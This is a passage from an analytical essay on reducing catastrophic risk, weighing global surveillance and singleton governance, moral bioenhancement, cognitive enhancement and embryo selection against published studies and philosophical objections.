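Policing individuals doesn't stop states from attacking each other. Bostrom thinks it could even make things worse, since the bloodiest wars in history depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. For Type-2a vulnerabilities, he looks to global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous disputes between states. In the first-strike example, a world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then carry out inspections to check that each had complied. It might keep some weapons itself in case a state cheated.

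Some dangers would require both kinds of control. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a single country would put everyone else at risk by refusing to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy. Other countries would want a way to force it to comply.

Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level a "singleton". This could be a world government or a superpower that dominated all the others, and he says such a superpower could in theory be enough to stabilize the world. AI might also concentrate power in this way. Bostrom's argument requires only an authority that can prevent devastation, and he notes that it need not be able to make states cooperate on anything else. But an authority that could overrule any nuclear-armed state on questions of survival would have few rivals to keep it within those limits.

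He doubts that states would create such an authority in time if they waited for a crisis. During the Cold War people knew about the danger of nuclear war, yet the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons and never got rid of them. The failure of the Baruch Plan supports this pessimism, but it is also a reason to doubt that states would agree to global governance in calmer times, when the danger is less obvious.

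### The case against a singleton

The most serious objection is lock-in. Bostrom himself calls a world government a potential single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, the new rulers might never allow an experiment that could show people a better way. Surveillance would make rebellion almost impossible. A bad world government would also have no neighbours to defeat it, take in its refugees or set a better example, so even honest mistakes could last for a very long time.

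A singleton would reduce the risk from black balls, but it could become a permanent tyranny, which would also count as an existential catastrophe. As an illustration, if there is a 10% chance of a black ball in the next century, and a singleton would prevent nine out of ten of the resulting disasters, it would lower the risk by nine percentage points. If permanent tyranny is as bad as the devastation prevented, the singleton is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming a tyranny is below about one in a thousand per year, which is a demanding standard for any government. At 1% per year, the chance over the century would be 63%.

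Bostrom replies that refusing to build such a system may not avoid the danger. A frightened government might build a much worse one during a crisis, and a careful project in calm times could prevent that.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as fixed when politics can change its size. He argues that totalitarianism drives people to want the end of the world. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Surveillance that gradually became totalitarian could therefore enlarge the group it was meant to stop. Ćirković would rather limit totalitarianism and deradicalize people who might join the residual.

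The effect would have to be very large to defeat a system that worked as intended. If surveillance stopped 99% of attackers but made the residual ten times larger, the number who got through would still fall tenfold. Ćirković's argument is stronger against a system that stops only half of them, or one that breaks down after decades of turning people against it. But his main evidence is a novel, and several of the real cases Kallenborn and Ackerman describe, including Aum Shinrikyo and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, came from democracies. Ćirković also accepts that something like the Panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

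He also proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others and marking the dangerous ones in advance. Bostrom says little in his paper about how to recognize a black ball, and such a map would fill that gap. But terrorists could read the map too. Nielsen worries that naming some dangerous technologies can be almost enough to bring them about, and notes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired the founders of several leading AI companies.

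Nielsen considers the Panopticon an extreme solution and suspects that there are others, but he also asks whether people could design surveillance that protects liberty. He is surprised at how little Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have harmed individuals, given how much information they hold. He sees room for improvement because existing systems mostly have weak outside oversight and seldom divide the work among bodies with different motives. In Bostrom's version of this idea, several independent parties would have to approve any use of the system, and each would see only the information it needed. A would-be tyrant would then need accomplices, as terrorists do now. But each party could also delay approval, and in Bostrom's worst case the police would have only hours.

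## Moral bioenhancement: the proposal to make people better

Bostrom expected little from improving people's motives unless someone found a way to re-engineer human nature. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had already called for research into moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, genetic selection or other biological means to make people behave more morally, in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) and the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Much of the debate since then has been about whether this would be morally right. Its effect on the risk of catastrophe would depend on who took the treatment and which feelings it strengthened.

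### The argument

Persson and Savulescu's first premise is that harming people is much easier than helping them to the same extent. Their example was the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which a student killed 32 people in, by their estimate, a couple of minutes. They wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives that quickly. The bioethicist John Harris, who became their most persistent critic, called the claim absurd in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). On a flight to Detroit in 2009, a passenger probably saved all 290 people on board by jumping on a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and vaccines can save millions.

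Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that few people will ever be in a position to save as many lives as any driver could take by ploughing into a crowd. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the campaign that eradicated it took ten years and had to reach every country. Someone who released the virus in major airports could start an epidemic much faster. Persson and Savulescu also argued that the greatest harm a person could do is larger than the greatest good, because the worst act would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, which they call "ultimate harm", while nobody can guarantee that such life will continue forever.

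Harris is right that defences can be fast and effective, but he concedes that nobody can ensure safety.

The next two premises, familiar from Turchin and Bostrom, are that science is giving more and more people the power to cause ultimate harm, and that in a population of billions a few will want to use it. According to the summary that Harris quotes, Persson and Savulescu saw two alternatives to moral enhancement: a drastic reduction in the human population, or mass genetic screening and selection. They thought there was no morally acceptable way to do either well enough.

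They then argued that human moral psychology suits a world that no longer exists. For most of history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and their tools affected only their surroundings. People still care mostly about those close to them and about the near future. They are numb to the suffering of large numbers of people and feel little responsibility for harm they fail to prevent. This is a good explanation of why voters do so little about climate change but a poor one of why anyone would want to kill everybody, so the argument concerns two dangers with different causes.

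The last premise is that ordinary moral education is too slow. In their chapter *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) note that the first great moral teachers lived some 2,500 years ago, and that people's morals have improved far less since then than their technology has. Scientific knowledge accumulates because each generation can learn it from the last. Moral progress is more like artistic skill, because most of what a person achieves is lost when they die.

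Rates of violence have nevertheless fallen far without any drugs. Persson and Savulescu accept this and give much of the credit to states and trade. They reply that the number of deaths depends both on how often people try to kill and on how effective their weapons are, and that weapons keep improving. The reply is fair, but the decline still shows that institutions can reduce how often people try to kill.

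### Cleverer before kinder

Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that cognitive enhancement would increase the danger if it came first. Cleverer people would speed up science, which would put weapons of mass destruction within more people's reach before anything had made those people more moral. In the risk formula, N would rise while p stayed the same. They compared the choice to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter.

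The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton objected to this comparison in *The perils of failing to enhance*. She argued that the gain from scientific progress is small only for people who already live well. It could be enormous for people with serious diseases or failing crops, and science might also prevent some catastrophes. She added that moral bioenhancement itself requires major scientific advances, so slowing science to reduce the danger would also delay the proposed remedy. Harris noted that people would die during each year of delay whom faster research could have saved.

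Persson and Savulescu replied that they had called scientific progress worse only "in one respect", and that they wanted faster research, with some of it directed at moral enhancement. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the danger they started from remains, because a discovery that helps some people find a moral drug may help others find a weapon, possibly sooner.

In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese suggest a two-stage compromise. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would get the new cognitive enhancements, after psychological screening. Once those researchers had produced a safe and effective moral treatment, anyone could have cognitive enhancement, provided they also took the moral treatment.

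The first stage is fairly safe if the group is small. If one person in a million wants to destroy humanity, the chance of finding such a person among 1,000 researchers is about 0.1% even without screening. A bigger worry is that the drugs would leak. Gordon and Ragonese accept that risk because they consider it smaller than the risk of having no moral enhancement. Their second stage combines the two strategies by making better motives a condition of greater power. It would fail if people could buy the cognitive drug in a country that sold it without conditions. It also does nothing about people who are already clever enough to be dangerous.

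Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether the two kinds of enhancement are separate. They argue that cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, which requires wisdom as well as knowledge. Derek, for example, memorizes sports statistics until he can no longer manage his friendships or make everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but his mind is not flourishing. Since wisdom is also a moral good, they think cognitive enhancement, properly understood, is less risky than Persson and Savulescu claim.

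That may be true of the ideal, but a drug company would sell something narrower. A pill that improves memory and concentration would help a terrorist learn microbiology as well as helping Derek learn more statistics. Carter and Gordon don't claim that cognitive enhancement is enough to make anyone moral. Their argument is a good reason to aim for wisdom, but little reassurance about the drugs people are likely to get first.

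### What the experiments found

In 2012 the most promising candidate for moral bioenhancement seemed to be oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues tested it in 2005 with a game in which an investor could give money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the money, and the stranger decided how much to return. Among 58 male investors, those who inhaled oxytocin gave 17% more on average than those who inhaled a placebo. In the oxytocin group, 45% gave the maximum, compared with 21% in the placebo group.

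In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 677 participants and found no effect on trust. That sample gave them a better than 95% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. The first result was therefore probably due to chance, or depended on a condition nobody has identified.

Oxytocin might not lower the risk of catastrophe even if it worked. Carsten de Dreu's group found that it made people more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own to save a larger group. In a game between teams, it made people cooperate more with their own team, but less with outsiders when refusing to cooperate protected the team. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge these results and say people would need to combine the hormone with reasoning that undermines racial and other prejudice. The results may be no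 more reliable than the original finding on trust. If they are real, giving oxytocin to the leaders of two hostile states could make war more likely.

The evidence on serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, is a little better. Common antidepressants called SSRIs increase its effect. Persson and Savulescu cite two experiments. In one, people taking the SSRI citalopram divided money more fairly. In the other, people with less of the substance the body uses to make serotonin cooperated less, but only in the first round of testing.

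In 2015 Molly Crockett and colleagues published experiments in which healthy adults could earn money by letting themselves or a stranger receive painful electric shocks. Of the 175 participants, 89 were in the part of the study that tested citalopram. Those on a placebo gave up about 44 pence per shock to spare a stranger, and those on citalopram gave up about 73 pence. But citalopram also raised the amount people gave up to spare themselves, from about 35 pence to 60. The drug may therefore have made people dislike pain more in general, without specifically making them more concerned for others.

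Other candidates have produced similarly limited results. In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers either propranolol, a heart drug, or a placebo. The drug reduced racial bias on a test of automatic associations but did not change the volunteers' stated attitudes. In a 2017 experiment with 32 people, the psychedelic psilocybin increased emotional empathy but did not affect moral decisions. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review from the same year, concluded that stimulation is likely to affect only some of the capacities behind moral behaviour, and not always in the desired direction.

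Much of the literature consists of ethical argument. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a 2014 review, already covered 85 articles on the arguments for and against. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* is a January 2025 research plan for another review of ethical arguments, not a trial.

These experiments mostly measured small choices by ordinary volunteers soon after they took a drug. They provide very little evidence about people who want to commit mass murder. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2012 that moral bioenhancement worthy of the name was then practically impossible and might not become possible in time to help.

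### What a small improvement could do

A drug with a weak effect could still be valuable if everyone took it. Suppose people's inclination to do serious harm follows a bell curve, and only the most extreme one in a million are dangerous. If a treatment lowered everyone's inclination by a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a small effect, the number of dangerous people would fall by almost two thirds. Turchin's hope of improving the average mood is therefore more plausible than it first seems, because a small change in the average can greatly change the number of people at the extreme.

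In the same calculation, the benefit disappears if the treatment affects people differently and widens the curve by just 5%. There would then be about 1.2 dangerous people per million, more than before. An experiment with 58 people, or even 677, could easily miss a change in spread that small. The dangerous few also may not be the end of a curve at all. If they have unusual beliefs or illnesses, a drug that makes typical people slightly kinder might not affect them.

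Cutting Bostrom's apocalyptic residual of 8,300 people by two thirds would leave about 3,000, and he expected halving the group to lower the risk only slightly. A programme that reached 99% of the residual and worked on 99% of those it reached would still leave about 165 people.

Persson and Savulescu give a lower figure for how many people would need treatment, probably hundreds of millions. That makes sense for climate change, where persuading a majority of voters in the democracies could be enough. It is far too few when one untreated person can cause the disaster. They admit in their book that some "morally warped individuals" would remain, so states would need to watch their citizens more closely. They would give up part of the right to privacy and restrict the publication of studies that could help terrorists build weapons. So for the most destructive individuals, the best-known advocates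 of better agents also rely on reducing the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

### Should it be compulsory?

Volunteers would also not be a random sample of the population. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that moral enhancements should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in water, because "those who should take them are least likely to be inclined to use them". A sadist, for example, has little reason to want more sympathy. Andersson (2014) objected to the whole proposal on these grounds, arguing in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* that the moral failings that make enhancement desirable would also prevent it from working.

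Most people might refuse moral bioenhancement, not just sadists. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Thomas Douglas, another early writer on the subject, mentions a survey about nineteen traits in which respondents were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness.

Persson and Savulescu's case for compulsion is easiest to accept for children, who already receive moral education without consenting to it. They argue that early treatment would probably work better, because a developing character is easier to influence than an established one, and that few people would later regret having become good. But if a state treated only children, most of the population would remain untreated for decades.

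The main objection is that compulsion would destroy freedom. Harris quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He argues that choosing good is no virtue if people cannot choose evil. Persson and Savulescu reply that a kind person who could never bring themselves to torture anyone isn't less free than a cruel one. A treatment that strengthened people's sympathy would make them act as naturally kind people already do, for the same reasons.

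*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) defends a more extreme case, an imaginary "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind just before they decide to commit murder, torture or rape. It leaves people free to commit smaller wrongs. Harris calls the machine horrific, while Persson and Savulescu think saving the victims matters far more than the lost freedom.

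However, the God Machine's inventors agree that it isn't moral enhancement. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* explains that someone whose freedom of action is restricted may keep all their immoral motives. The machine belongs with Bostrom's preventive policing, because it stops people from being holders but doesn't make them better. Anyone who gained control of it could also change everyone's mind about anything, including whether to switch it off.

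The philosopher Vojin Rakić argued that compulsory enhancement would itself be a form of ultimate harm, because it would take away something essential to being human. Gibson (2020) describes this dispute in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* and reports that Persson and Savulescu have since moved away from universal compulsion.

Gibson thinks a voluntary programme might be enough, because behaviour spreads like a disease. One study found that people who experience rudeness at work become ruder to others. If enough people took a treatment that made them less likely to pick up and pass on bad behaviour, those who refused it would also be exposed to less of it, much as herd immunity protects unvaccinated people.

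In the simplest model of an epidemic, if each case leads to R others, an outbreak dies out once more than 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. If R is 3, that is two thirds. If the treatment worked in only 80% of people, about 83% would have to take it. But the model assumes that people mix at random. Measles still spreads in communities where many parents refuse vaccination. People drawn to mass violence find each other too, for example in the online subcultures that Lawfare described, and people who refused the treatment would probably cluster in those same groups.

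Gibson accepts that nobody knows the threshold for herd immunity, that it may be too high to reach without compulsion, and that governments already struggle to maintain vaccination rates. Herd immunity would also not directly stop people who came to want destruction on their own, so the police would still have to find them. A voluntary programme could make that easier by leaving fewer suspects, but it could not replace surveillance if one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe.

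### When stronger morals make people more dangerous

Another worry, besides the treatment missing dangerous people, is that it could make some of them worse. Torres (2017), in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, argues that moral bioenhancement might reduce the threat from certain kinds of malicious agents while significantly increasing the threat from others. Torres concludes that it should either be compulsory or not be available to the public at all.

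The types of agent Torres listed in 2016 suggest how this could happen. A school shooter who felt more sympathy for his classmates would probably be less likely to kill them. But an ecoterrorist who wants to save the biosphere from humanity may already have plenty of sympathy, most of it for other species. More sympathy could make animal suffering harder to bear and a drastic remedy more attractive. An apocalyptic believer with a stronger sense of justice might become more eager to see the wicked punished.

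Persson and Savulescu reply that enhanced sympathy is the capacity to feel more sympathy when there is reason to, and an ecoterrorist has very good reason to feel for the people he would kill. If the drug increased his sympathy for everyone equally, it might well stop him. But it could mostly strengthen the attachments he already has, as the experiments on oxytocin and outsiders suggest. Nobody has tested which would happen in a person with extreme beliefs.

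A voluntary programme might be the worst choice. Suppose there are 100 dangerous people, of whom 80 are callous and 20 are zealots who think they are serving a moral cause. The treatment makes half of the callous people who take it harmless, but it also turns some harmless sympathizers into dangerous zealots, doubling the number of zealots to 40. If the zealots and their sympathizers volunteer and the callous refuse, there will be 120 dangerous people, compared with 80 if everyone is treated. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Torres.

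| Policy | Dangerous callous people | Dangerous zealots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Everyone takes it | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Only volunteers take it | 80 | 40 | 120 |

With these numbers Torres's conclusion holds, because compulsion is better than a ban and a ban is better than free choice. But compulsion is better than a ban only if the treatment doesn't increase the number of zealots too much. If it tripled their number, universal use would achieve nothing, and if it quadrupled their number, universal use would leave 120 dangerous people. A government would need to know these effects to justify forcing anyone to take the drug, but dangerous people are too rare for an ordinary trial to measure the effects.

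A ban on public use would still allow treatment of selected people. Staff who work with the deadliest pathogens already undergo checks, and a government could require an effective moral treatment as a further condition of access. The treatment would then need to reach thousands of people instead of billions. Moral enhancement would lower the risk most where access was already restricted to so few people that there might be no willing attacker among them.

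### What "more moral" would have to mean

Persson and Savulescu mainly want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They describe this as largely a matter of motivating people to do what they already believe to be right. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, distinguishes making people more moral from merely making them more motivated to be moral. The distinction matters for catastrophic risk because someone who believes that humanity ought to end, but is too squeamish or lazy to act on it, would become more dangerous if they were more motivated to do what they believe is right.

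A better target would be reluctance to do harm, even for a good cause. Even a negative utilitarian would be harmless if they could not bear to kill. Citalopram may slightly increase this reluctance. *Normal Human Variation* describes an experiment in which the drug made people less likely to approve of killing one person to save several. Many philosophers would say it made some of the participants' answers worse. This reluctance might also stop someone from shooting a terrorist, but fewer people would be willing to destroy the world for an idea.

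Making leaders more reluctant to harm could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on the belief that a leader would retaliate. If only one side's leaders took the treatment and the other side knew it, attacking them might look safer. To avoid this, both sides would have to take it together and verify that the other had done so, which is much like the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan.

Well-meaning scientists are a different problem, because more altruism could make a scientist who is too optimistic about the effects of publishing more determined to publish. Such a person needs to doubt their own judgement more and be more willing to defer to colleagues. Kindness would not prevent accidents either. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

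Climate change is the case that best fits the original list of virtues. Voters who cared more about strangers and future generations would be more willing to pay for clean energy, and no single untreated person could undo the result. But a tax that made coal more expensive than clean energy might make the drug unnecessary.

Somebody would have to choose among these traits, and the people choosing would be as flawed as everyone else, which Persson and Savulescu call a bootstrapping problem. A government might prefer obedience to kindness. Even an honest mistake would be serious, because treating everyone the same way would give them all the same flaw and make them more likely to fail together. Introducing the treatment over several generations would give people time to notice a flaw, but Persson and Savulescu turned to biology because they thought there wasn't that much time.

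## Raising intelligence: fewer mistakes, more capable agents

Moral enhancement would not stop people from accidentally dropping vials or misreading alarms, so Torres suggested adding cognitive enhancement. Greater intelligence could lower the risk of catastrophe by helping people make fewer mistakes and cooperate better. But it could also raise the risk by giving more people the ability to cause a catastrophe, which is why Persson and Savulescu warned against enhancing cognition before morals.

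In the risk formula, fewer errors and better cooperation lower p, while greater ability raises N. When the risk is small, it is almost proportional to N × p, so a programme that halved p but tripled N would raise the risk by about half. For example, if 500 holders each have a 0.01% chance per decade, the risk is 4.9%, and it rises to 7.2% with 1,500 holders at 0.005% each.

That example assumes all the danger comes from accidents. If half of it comes from malice, and raising intelligence halves only the accidents, p falls by just a quarter and N × p more than doubles.

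### Intelligence and accidents

Torres cited studies linking general intelligence to fewer accidents, and several large studies have found such a link. *Cognitive Performance in Late Adolescence and the Subsequent Risk of Subdural Hematoma* tracked Swedish conscripts for later bleeding between the skull and the brain, which usually results from a blow to the head. The fifth with the lowest intelligence scores had 2.31 times the risk of the fifth with the highest. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, which followed people for 68 years, found that those with higher childhood scores were less likely to die from external causes, which include accidents.

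These studies don't prove that intelligence prevents accidents. In the Swedish study the link was strongest for injuries from assault, and more intelligent people tend to have safer jobs and live in safer places. But intelligence is probably more than a stand-in for social class. The review *Are There Changes in Inequalities in Injuries?* describes research on Swedish men in which intelligence and psychological functioning together accounted for 38% to 52% of the gaps in injury deaths by income, education and occupation.

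Even at face value, the effect is modest. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the top and bottom fifths of scorers are about 42 points apart on average. If the risk falls by the same proportion with every point, five extra points would cut it by about 10%, and 15 points by about 26%. Findings about head injuries are also weak evidence about laboratory leaks. The people who handle dangerous viruses are already well educated, yet, as Torres notes, a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with H5N1. The physicists who misjudged the Castle Bravo bomb were also intelligent.

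In the same 2016 paper, Torres argued that there is no strong connection between intelligence and the ability to avoid errors. Torres called this the "orthogonality thesis of fallibility", after Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Torres cited humanity's own record as evidence. Humans have the most developed neocortex of any animal, yet they are changing the climate and driving other species extinct. They have also unintentionally added many dangers to a handful of improbable natural ones. Torres concluded that even a friendly superintelligent AI might destroy humanity by mistake.

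Torres's argument is better evidence that intelligence raises N than that it fails to lower p. Human intelligence increased the damage that one mistake can do and the number of people who could make it. A chimpanzee may well make more mistakes per decision than a chemist, but it cannot poison a river. The accident studies are compatible with this, because the total danger can grow even as each person becomes more careful.

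### Cooperation in repeated games

People also cause disasters by failing to cooperate when it would benefit them all. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) tested whether more intelligent groups are better at cooperating. Students at the University of Warwick came to two sessions, with a day in between. In the main version of the experiment, the researchers measured the students' intelligence in the first session and used the scores to sort them into higher and lower groups for the second, without telling them how they were sorted. Across all versions, 792 students took part.

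The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 48 points each, and if both defect, they get 25 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so a pair played four rounds on average.

A player who defects against a cooperative partner gains two points immediately but can lose far more later. Steady cooperation earns an average of 192 points over the four rounds. A player who defects in the first round, against someone who then never cooperates again, can expect 50 points in that round and 25 in each of the other three, or 125 in total.

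The groups behaved similarly at first. With experience, the higher-scoring groups cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, while the lower-scoring groups stayed at about 40%. Much of the gap arose because players in the lower-scoring groups more often defected just after both partners had cooperated. The researchers compare this to "goal neglect", in which a person knows a rule but fails to apply it. In two other games, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups did about equally well.

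The more intelligent players were not simply nicer. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had cooperated because it felt right. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, both groups cooperated at similarly low rates, apart from one unusual session.

*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared groups separated by intelligence score with mixed groups, using 214 participants in Heidelberg. In the first 20 games, the lower-scoring groups cooperated about 22% less often than the mixed groups, and the higher-scoring groups about 10% more often. Mixing raised cooperation overall, but the more intelligent players earned less and became less forgiving after a partner defected. In the paper's model, harsher strategies spread when players make more mistakes in carrying out their plans.

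Differences in intelligence can hinder cooperation more when people know about them. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players how intelligent their partners were reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. Two rival states might therefore find it harder to cooperate if one openly enhanced its leaders' intelligence.

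Arms control resembles the main game, since a state that cheats may gain a small advantage now and lose a valuable agreement later. Leaders who considered the long-term consequences would probably break fewer treaties. But the experiments measured the average behavior of groups of students with a few pounds at stake, not the behavior of the rare person who wants to cause a catastrophe. Intelligence might even help such people, because conspirators also have to resist betraying one another.

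*The case for radically enhancing humanity* suggests that cognitive enhancement might improve the motives of some extremists by correcting their faulty reasoning and making them more open-minded. It cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's idea that rising average IQs helped to reduce violence by making people better at abstract thought. But the article concedes that a lack of intelligence or true beliefs is not what makes ecoterrorists and "misguided ethicists" dangerous. For example, a negative utilitarian who wants to end all suffering may be reasoning well from a terrible premise.

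### How many people could do it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than two decades, coined a "Moore's law of mad science", which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. It is a joke based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But the mechanism is real, because scientists turn difficult discoveries into kits, software and published methods that let people with less ability repeat them.

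Suppose that anyone with an IQ of at least 160 could destroy the world today, and that the IQs of the world's 8.3 billion people follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Both assumptions are crude, but they show how quickly the number of people able to destroy the world would grow if intelligence rose.

| Minimum IQ | Years until it falls this far | People at or above it |
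|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | 260,000 |
| 155 | 7.5 | 1.0 million |
| 150 | 15 | 3.6 million |
| 145 | 22.5 | 11 million |
| 140 | 30 | 32 million |

Raising everyone's IQ by five points would have the same effect on N as lowering the minimum by five. N, the number of holders, would nearly quadruple at once, but the accident studies suggest that p would fall by perhaps 10%. N × p would therefore be about three and a half times as large.

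That exaggerates the danger, because nobody can destroy the world by intelligence alone. If a weapon also needs scarce materials or a specialized laboratory, greater intelligence doesn't turn people without access to them into holders. Restricting access therefore makes it safer to raise intelligence. If a weapon is so simple that everyone can already make it, greater intelligence also adds no holders, and it might help someone find a defence.

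Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to increase human intelligence, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that human intelligence amplification (HIA) should help people who want good outcomes more than people who want bad ones. Like Persson and Savulescu, he thinks that harming is easier than helping, but he sees this as a reason to raise intelligence, because helping takes more understanding. People can also keep trying to build something destructive until it works, while those trying to prevent the disaster may get only one chance.

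The premise is plausible, but the conclusion depends on what people can already do. If causing harm takes less understanding than defending against it, a moderate rise in intelligence could enable many people to cause harm before anyone can develop a defence. The argument works best for dangers that people can already create but can't yet remedy.

Benson-Tilsen also applies the "reversal test", which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised for proposals to change human traits. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would lower existential risk. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so raising it probably helps. But someone persuaded by Torres's account of human history might accept that a less intelligent species would be safer from its own inventions. Benson-Tilsen's own list of counterarguments, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, suggests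 why it might not be a coincidence if the present level were the safest. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a fast change could leave them less able to control dangerous technology.

### Benevolence, intelligence and power

Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2020, proposed a framework for deciding whose abilities to increase. They describe any actor, from one person to a government, by three traits. Benevolence is how well its values fit the goal of a good long-term future. Intelligence covers the knowledge and reasoning that help it make and carry out plans, and power covers its other resources, such as money, political office or physical force.

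Someone who wants to help future generations might campaign against nuclear power, which Aird and Shovelain use as an example of a well-meant mistake. Greater intelligence might lead that person to change course, while greater power would only make the campaign more effective. Aird and Shovelain therefore consider benevolence the safest trait to increase, followed by intelligence and then power.

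More intelligence helps only if the actor is benevolent enough. Below some threshold of benevolence, it makes bad plans more effective. Aird and Shovelain don't say where the threshold lies, and they expect it to depend on the kind of knowledge. It might be safe for a purely self-interested army to learn which global problems matter most, but dangerous for it to learn biotechnology.

Suppose that teaching the public a technique lets the average well-meaning person prevent one unit of harm and the average malicious person cause h units. Teaching it does more good than harm only if well-meaning people outnumber malicious ones by more than h to one. The value of h may be close to 1 for ordinary skills, but it could be well over a million for a method of making a deadly pathogen. Bostrom guessed that more than one person in a million would willingly destroy civilization.

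One reader asked which of the three traits is easiest to change, and guessed that benevolence is the hardest and intelligence perhaps the easiest. Aird replied that this comparison could be misleading, because only some increases in intelligence are good, and limiting increases to the right people or the right kinds of knowledge might be harder than raising benevolence. He also expected large differences within each trait. For example, teaching someone facts about the biggest risks is probably easier than improving their critical thinking in general.

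Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom on human enhancement, suggested looking for tools that are more useful for good ends than for bad ones. Strict standards for reproducing experiments, for example, give influence to scientists with real results and make it harder for them to use that influence to promote false ones. Such tools could improve decisions without making anyone better at building weapons, whereas a general rise in IQ is much less selective.

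### What embryo selection can do

Companies already sell embryo selection as a way to raise a child's expected IQ. In IVF, doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can then read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents use the scores to choose which embryo to implant, and the process involves no gene editing.

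If the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, then

expected gain = i × s

where i is how far the best embryo is expected to lie above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 with two embryos, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. In a 2014 paper, Shulman and Bostrom took s to be 7.5 IQ points, which assumes nearly complete knowledge of the relevant genes.

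Real scores are less accurate. *Embryo selection*, an analysis that extends their work, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about three points with the best score available in 2016, and at most nine with any score based on common genetic variants. According to PsyPost's *How well can genetic scores predict IQ?*, a review of earlier scores found that they explained about 6% of the variation in intelligence. The score described in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* explains 16.4% in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

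Parents, however, choose among siblings, and a score that predicts differences between strangers may partly reflect which families are better off. Scores therefore need testing on pairs of siblings, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested the new score on 4,642 pairs in UK Biobank and 736 pairs in a second study, and found that the score kept about 88% of its predictive strength within families. After correcting for the inaccuracy of short intelligence tests, it estimated the association within families at about 0.45. That would make s about 4.8 points, which gives the last column of the table.

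| Embryos to choose from | Gain with Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Gain with the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 12.0 points |

The last row is hypothetical, since hardly any couple has a hundred embryos. Producing that many would probably require making eggs from other cells, which nobody can yet do for human patients.

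There are reasons to doubt even the smaller figures. The 2026 paper comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, although it reports similar results with a score built from public data. The effect was about a third weaker in African Americans. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes a twin study in which much of the scores' predictive power for cognitive traits came from differences between families. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that prediction is even harder for embryos than for adults. Comparing selected children with their siblings would be the direct test, but the first children chosen with the new scores are still too young.

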